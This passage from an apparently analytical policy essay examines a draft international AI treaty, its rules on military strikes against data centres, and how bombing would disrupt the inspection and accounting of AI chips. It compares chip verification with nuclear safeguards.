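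Article XII also requires an attack to be necessary and proportionate and, except in an emergency, to come only after measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. An attack could not be a pretext for seizing territory or changing a government, a useful restriction because Saddam Hussein must have seen Desert Fox as an attempt to remove him. The attacker would have to announce what it was targeting and what would make it stop. However, the draft lowers the burden of proof by presuming that any unauthorised AI development beyond its limits is aimed at superintelligence.

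An attack would have to end in any of three circumstances:

- the coalition certified that the banned activity had stopped;
- there was verified surrender or destruction of the chips or other equipment, possibly with new safeguards;
- the attacking country decided that the threat had passed.

Scher and colleagues therefore address verification after a strike, which is missing from Stokes's recommendations and from the proposal by Hendrycks and his co-authors. Stating publicly what would end the strikes could also preserve some leverage. A government that had lost one data centre might hand over its chips to save the others if it believed the attacker would keep its word.

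But Article XII contains no procedure for getting inspectors into a country that has just been bombed. A member would still have a duty to admit them, as Iran has under its safeguards agreement, but a country outside the treaty would never have accepted that duty. Verified surrender also requires the cooperation of a government under attack, and certifying that research has stopped would be difficult without access to the people who did it. Without either surrender or certification, the attacking country could declare the threat over even though no inspector had seen what survived.

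Scher and colleagues cite Desert Fox, Stuxnet and the June 2025 strikes on Iran as precedents for such action. They note that a precedent shows only that governments can take a step, not that it will work. In discussing Article XII, they do not mention that UN disarmament inspectors stayed out of Iraq for almost four years after Desert Fox, or that the June strikes ended inspection at Iran's enrichment plants. The two bombing campaigns support the claim that governments are willing to use force, but they are poor precedents for ending an attack through verification.

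The draft addresses governments that try to escape inspection by withdrawing. A government would have to give 12 months' notice, compared with three months under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and remove or disable its large chip clusters before it left. It could still be attacked afterwards. Scher and colleagues also suggest that the United States and China might install switches in each other's chip clusters that would let either side shut them down. This form of sabotage by consent would leave the buildings and records intact for inspectors, but each side would have to trust the other not to use the switch to gain an advantage.

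### Whether anyone would know when to strike

MAIM works only if governments can tell what their rivals are doing. They can photograph a data centre from orbit, but they cannot tell from a photograph whether the computers inside are training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. In an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants faced a Chinese crash programme to develop advanced AI. They found that they had to judge whether the technical claims implied by its timetable were true. A government that judged wrongly might attack a project years from success or ignore one that was nearly finished.

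Hendrycks and his co-authors rely partly on espionage to fill this gap. That is reasonable for the largest projects, which employ many people and use a lot of equipment. Scher and colleagues also think a determined intelligence service would probably notice a big secret effort, but they are less confident that it would notice a few researchers developing a new method on ordinary computers. Their draft would protect and offer asylum to whistleblowers, who might know about work that satellites and hackers would miss.

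Unclear red lines are a related problem. A nuclear test is a distinct event that other countries can detect, but Stokes warns that the emergence of AGI may be "neither discrete nor observable". Two governments could agree that superintelligence was intolerable and still disagree about whether the latest model was a step towards it. Under MAIM, they would discuss their escalation ladders in advance, which would at least reveal some of these disagreements before a crisis.

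The draft by Scher and colleagues limits the number of operations used to train a model, which inspectors can measure more easily than intelligence. They admit that nobody knows where the danger starts, so they set the limit low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about four times the permitted amount of computation to train. Even this limit would soon become less meaningful if research continued. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, in two years a permitted training run could achieve what takes nine times as much computation today, so the draft also restricts research.

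### Whether a strike would do more than delay

The same estimate gives a rough idea of how much time a strike would buy. If a share *r* of a project's computing power survives, nobody replaces the rest, and methods keep improving threefold each year, the delay in years is

ln(1 ÷ *r*) ÷ ln 3

A strike that destroyed two-thirds of the computing power would delay the project by one year, and one that destroyed eight-ninths would delay it by two. Buying new chips would shorten the delay, while killing researchers or destroying their work could lengthen it.

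The result also depends on what the government does with its remaining chips. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* varies the share of computing power destroyed, whether the attacker also hits the supply chain, whether it strikes once or repeatedly, and whether the victim gives its remaining chips to its leading project. The last factor can matter a great deal. Suppose the leading project uses a third of a country's AI chips and a strike destroys two-thirds of the country's total. If the government gives the project all the surviving chips, the project will have as much computing power as before and lose hardly any time, assuming it can connect them.

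Supporters of MAIM can reply that deterrence does not depend on permanent destruction. If a government expects its rivals to sabotage every new attempt, it may decide not to try. But its rivals would have to find each attempt, and the first strike might have ended the inspections that would have shown them where to look. None of the online model's four settings covers whether anyone can inspect what survives.

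### Hidden and hardened data centres

Threatening visible data centres gives governments a reason to hide them or put them underground, as Iran did with Fordow. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* describes data centres as "costly to conceal". In late 2025 Scher and colleagues thought that large secret government facilities probably did not exist yet, but that this might change once governments understood what was at stake. More efficient chips would also make such facilities easier to hide by reducing the electricity they need.

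Hendrycks and his co-authors want data centres to remain open to observation and far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer people. In effect, they are asking governments to leave their most valuable AI projects exposed. The 1972 treaty limiting American and Soviet missile defences is a precedent, since it was meant to keep both countries vulnerable. But each side knew that the other's nuclear forces would survive a first attack. A government that hid a data centre while its rival's remained exposed might gain a decisive lead, so neither government would want to rely on the other's openness without a way to check it.

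The draft treaty would make hiding a large data centre a violation in itself and forbid members to obstruct each other's satellites. These rules would help as long as inspections continued. But after a strike, a government would have good reason to move its remaining chips somewhere less visible, and the attacker could not easily tell whether it was protecting ordinary computing or starting a secret project.

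### Restraint as a way to prevent attacks

A leading country could also make an attack less likely by holding back its largest training runs, because a rival would then have less to fear from waiting and less reason to risk striking first. Unlike MAIM, restraint does not require anyone to prove that a threat is serious.

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone paused AI development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but did not stop others, the next country might need a couple of years to catch up. The leader would therefore be giving up an advantage that might not last long anyway, but it would want some assurance that its rival would not overtake it.

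Restraint would also affect a rival's decision only if the rival could see it, and satellite pictures alone would not show that training had stopped. A country that paused training would keep its chips, so it could resume quickly. Scher and colleagues recognise that this makes breakout time short, and estimate that scrapping the chips and the factories that make them might lengthen it to a decade or more. They still prefer to keep the chips under inspection, because people could keep using existing AI and they think monitoring could detect a violation in time.

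## What a strike would do to the accounting of AI chips

Scher and colleagues would keep AI chips under inspection instead of scrapping them, but no international agreement limits AI training yet and no inspectorate counts AI chips. No strike has therefore interrupted such a count. Any estimate of the damage a strike would do to one has to come from proposed inspection systems and from what happened to nuclear and chemical inspections.

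### How inspectors could check a limit on training

The number of operations in a training run is

operations = chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed in use × seconds

Inspectors have to know how many chips a country has, where they are and what they are being used for. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide this work into preventing monitored chips from being used to break the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as limits get stricter, because fewer chips are then enough for a violation.

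Under the draft treaty by Scher and his co-authors, each country would have 120 days to register every cluster above the 16-chip limit. The register would list the chips' location, type and number, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. The country would update it at least every 90 days.

Inspectors could compare the register with sales records, because few companies make the parts. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, and three firms make the special memory. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. In a separate search limited to large sites, Epoch AI located the buildings that house about 15 per cent of the chips.

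It is harder to establish what the chips are doing. Chips exchange much more data when they train a model than when they run a finished one, so inspectors could require slow connections at sites that are allowed only to run models. They could also meter electricity and network traffic, and rerun part of a declared job to see whether the result matches. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues suggest adopting the IAEA's practices of installing tamper-evident cameras and checking a building's design for hidden rooms, which could hold undeclared chips.

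| Method | What it could show | State of development | After a strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and infrared images | large data centres | in use | still works for large sites |
| Sales and supply records | who bought the chips | partly compiled by researchers | copies survive abroad |
| Register of serial numbers | which chips should be where | proposed | copies survive, up to 90 days old |
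| Inspectors and cameras | whether the chips are in place | routine in nuclear plants | nothing until inspectors return |
| Power and network meters | whether chips are training a model | still to be built for this purpose | lost in the bombed hall |
| Controls built into chips | where a chip is and how it is used | two to five years away, by one estimate | no use on broken or disconnected chips |
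| Secure data centre trusted by both sides | whether declared jobs were genuine | still to be built | works unless bombs hit it too |

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concluded that governments could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after about five years of serious effort. One of its schemes requires special monitoring hardware in every data centre, plus a separate data centre that both sides have checked and trust to process confidential records. The report uses deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers will be able to spread training over many small sites with little loss of speed.

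Fujimoto and Benz (2026) are more doubtful in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. They point out that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that experts can check independently, and that nobody has an equivalent for detecting harmful behaviour in an AI system before it occurs. This objection is stronger against rules about how a model may behave than against limits on compute, because inspectors can count chips and measure their power draw.

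### Destroyed, broken or removed

A bombed data centre would probably be safer to enter than a bombed enrichment plant. It might contain unexploded bombs and unstable floors, but no uranium hexafluoride. If the government agreed, inspectors could soon start to count:

chips unaccounted for = registered chips − intact chips − identified remains − recorded transfers

Chips are separate, numbered items, like fuel assemblies, so the difference between the recorded and counted totals should be exactly zero. Inspectors can match an intact chip to its register entry. But a fire may destroy the printed number, and inspectors can read a number stored in the circuits only if the chip still works. Most of the silicon should still be in the rubble, because it melts at about 1,400°C, hotter than most building fires. But fragments would not show which chips they came from, and an owner could remove working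 chips and leave scrap in their place.

UNSCOM weighed scrap to account for Iraq's home-made missiles, but weighing would be a crude way to count chips. If 35,000 chips were in pieces and inspectors could estimate the number to within 10 per cent, their count could be off by up to 3,500.

A strike would damage many chips without putting them beyond use. At Amazon's data centres in the Gulf, water from firefighting added to the damage. A workshop might be able to repair some wet or scorched chips, and the draft treaty counts broken chips as working until inspectors certify their destruction. Missing chips would stay on the register until somebody found their remains. This is stricter than nuclear accounting, in which an operator can record missing uranium as a loss. The draft leaves the method of certification to an unwritten annex, and inspectors may never be able to certify the destruction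 of chips that a direct hit has pulverised.

An attacker could make the chips easier to count by hitting the chillers and power supply instead of the computer halls. The chips would stop working but remain in their racks with their serial numbers legible. But the owner could then drive them away before inspectors arrived. At eight chips to a standard server, ten thousand chips fit into 1,250 servers, which a modest convoy of lorries could carry.

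### Records and monitoring devices

The register would survive a strike because the treaty's technical body would hold a copy, but the copy could be 90 days old. Members would normally have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval before moving chips. In an emergency they could move the chips first and report the move as soon as practicable. A government that expected an air raid would have a good reason to use that exception. As with Iran's uranium since June 2025, inspectors could not tell a lawful evacuation from a diversion until they saw the chips again.

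Bombs would destroy the cameras and meters in the hall, though not any recordings already sent abroad. Damage to the secure data centre in the Oxford scheme would be more serious, because it could stop the checks on every other hall in the country, including those the attack missed. Building the centre in a third country would reduce this risk.

Under the draft, if inspectors cannot be sure what chips are doing, the owner must switch them off, and inspectors must keep confirming that they are off. That would work well for chips that survived a strike, because a chip without power cannot train anything. But confirming that the chips are off requires inspectors on site, or instruments that they trust, so a government that shut them out would also defeat this safeguard.

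Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if every new chip goes straight into a monitored site, inspectors need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. After a strike, inspectors would have to search the country again, this time for chips they had already registered.

### Whether the owner would readmit inspectors

A private company may own the chips, but the government controls access to the country, and their interests may differ. The company would want its surviving chips back in service and the destroyed ones replaced. Under the draft treaty, it could run a large cluster only under monitoring, and makers could sell new chips only within the treaty's tracking system. A bombed country that depended on imports would therefore gain something by readmitting inspectors. Iraq and Syria admitted inspectors when they, too, had something to gain. Iran makes its own centrifuges,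 so nobody could offer it a similar bargain.

This leverage would be weaker against China, which American discussions of strikes are mostly about. China has its own emerging chip industry, and Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into the country. China could therefore replace some losses without accepting inspection.

The government would have its own reasons to refuse. Its armed forces and intelligence agencies may use some of the same data centres. The attacker could also use a count of intact chips to judge how well the strike had worked and whether to strike again. The draft permits less intrusive checks at sensitive sites, but after an attack the other side would most want to inspect those sites.

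### A register the attacker already has

Iran has complained that the IAEA leaks information to its enemies, though this is unproven. Under the draft treaty, no leak would be needed, because the technical body would give the United States and China all the information it received, unfiltered, including registers and inspection results. Those two governments are the most likely to attack each other's data centres. The draft's commentary lists easier disabling as an advantage of gathering chips in a few places.

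How much the register would help an attacker depends on the size of the site. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, and a building that uses that much power is hard to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program that searches satellite images for data centres. In a test, it found every one above 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, and missed all four below that size. The test was small, but it suggests that the register would mainly reveal the locations of smaller sites. At large sites, it could still show which hall contained the best chips.

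Rivals have accepted such disclosure before. Under the START I treaty of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates of their declared strategic weapons in a classified agreement. Each could retaliate if the other misused the list, as India and Pakistan can. China and the United States might accept a chip register because they could also retaliate, but a smaller country with large data centres and no means of retaliation would take a greater risk.

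The technical body could instead keep the register to itself and release an entry only when an inspection was due. The draft has it share the register because the drafters believe Washington and Beijing will trust only their own analysis. The same openness that would persuade the two governments to sign would therefore make it harder for either to readmit inspectors after an attack.

### Ten thousand missing chips

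Suppose that bombs hit a declared hall of 100,000 H100-class chips. Inspectors return to find 55,000 intact, identify the remains of 35,000 and cannot account for 10,000. The draft rates an H100 at 990 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit number format often used for training, or about 10¹⁵. If the missing chips work and run at 40 per cent of that speed, they can perform

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10²³ operations a day

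Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for AI agreements. Four of them set a limit on training, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The table shows how long the missing chips would take to exceed each limit, and how many chips would be needed to exceed it in a year.

| Limit on operations | Where the figure comes from | Time for 10,000 chips | Chips needed to pass it in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
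| 10²³ | draft treaty, for further training of an existing model | 7 hours | 8 |
| 10²⁴ | draft treaty, for a new model | 3 days | 80 |
| 10²⁵ | another proposal of 2025 | 29 days | 800 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | a 2025 estimate for the largest training run | 4 years | 40,000 |
| 10²⁷ | two further proposals of 2025 | 8 years | 80,000 |

The last column gives a rough equivalent of the IAEA's significant quantity. Under the draft treaty it is 80 chips, less than a thousandth of those in the hall, so inspectors would have to account for more than 99.9 per cent of the chips to rule out a violation within a year. The 10,000 missing chips would be about 125 times that number. Under a limit of 10²⁷, the missing chips would be only an eighth of the number needed for a violation within a year, and inspectors could tolerate the loss while they kept looking.

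These times assume that the owner has a building ready, with about 13 megawatts of power, enough cooling and fast connections between the chips. Without one, preparing a site could take far longer than the training. But Scher and colleagues calculate that 10,000 chips would need only 1.2 days to reach 10²⁴ operations, because they assume a faster 8-bit format and 50 per cent use.

Either way, the treaty's procedures would be too slow to catch the training run in progress, because it could be over before the accused government's five days to explain itself had passed. Inspectors would have to find the chips before anyone switched them on.

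A training run of 10²⁴ operations would not necessarily produce a dangerous model. Developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than that by mid-2025. The immediate damage would be to confidence in the treaty, since neither side could show that the other was keeping to the limit. The draft sets a limit that requires accounting for almost every chip, but it also permits bombing the places where inspectors count them. Strikes would do less harm to verification under a looser limit, but a looser limit might also permit the system the treaty was meant to prevent.

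### How chips differ from uranium

Inspectors would find a large stock of missing chips easier to trace than missing uranium, because chips are useful only when they are running. A cylinder of enriched uranium can sit undetected in a tunnel for decades, whereas 10,000 running H100s draw as much electricity as a small town and give off nearly all of it as heat. This weakens the argument that strikes foreclose verification of big projects, since satellites and electricity records could partly replace inspectors.

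The advantage disappears as the sites get smaller. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or a hotel, and 100 chips fit into a 12-metre container. An owner could split 10,000 chips among ten ordinary-looking buildings and lose little speed if the Oxford report's assumption about dispersed training is right. Deliberate concealment makes detection harder at every size, and Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could not rule out even a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that reactors like those on aircraft carriers could power a large site without using the public grid.

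Chips also wear out or become obsolete within a few years, while uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years. Uranium that Iran may have hidden in 2025 will still be usable in 2045, but a hidden stock of chips will gradually fail unless the owner can replace them. Few factories can make replacements, and Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory infeasible at present. Iraq, by contrast, could mine its own uranium. The damage a strike does to chip accounting therefore shrinks somewhat over time, though it would shrink less if training methods kept improving.

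Models can be copied, unlike nuclear material, and this strengthens the argument that strikes foreclose later verification. A strike may destroy every computer that trained a model but leave a copy of its weights, the numbers that make up the finished model, on a storage device elsewhere. Although inspectors can check that a chip is in its rack, they cannot prove that nobody has kept a copy of a file. An owner who still had the weights could use 10,000 missing chips to run the model immediately, or to exceed the treaty's limit on further training within a day. Know-how also survives bombing, as it did in Iran. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 research staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. Inspectors could interview many of them, but only if the bombed government allowed it.

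A developer that has lost its data centre can also rent chips in another country, whereas no government can rent a centrifuge hall abroad. If the host country belonged to the treaty, inspectors would monitor the rented chips and might see more of the project than they had before the strike. If it did not, the work would continue out of their reach, and even full access to the bombed country would not reveal it.
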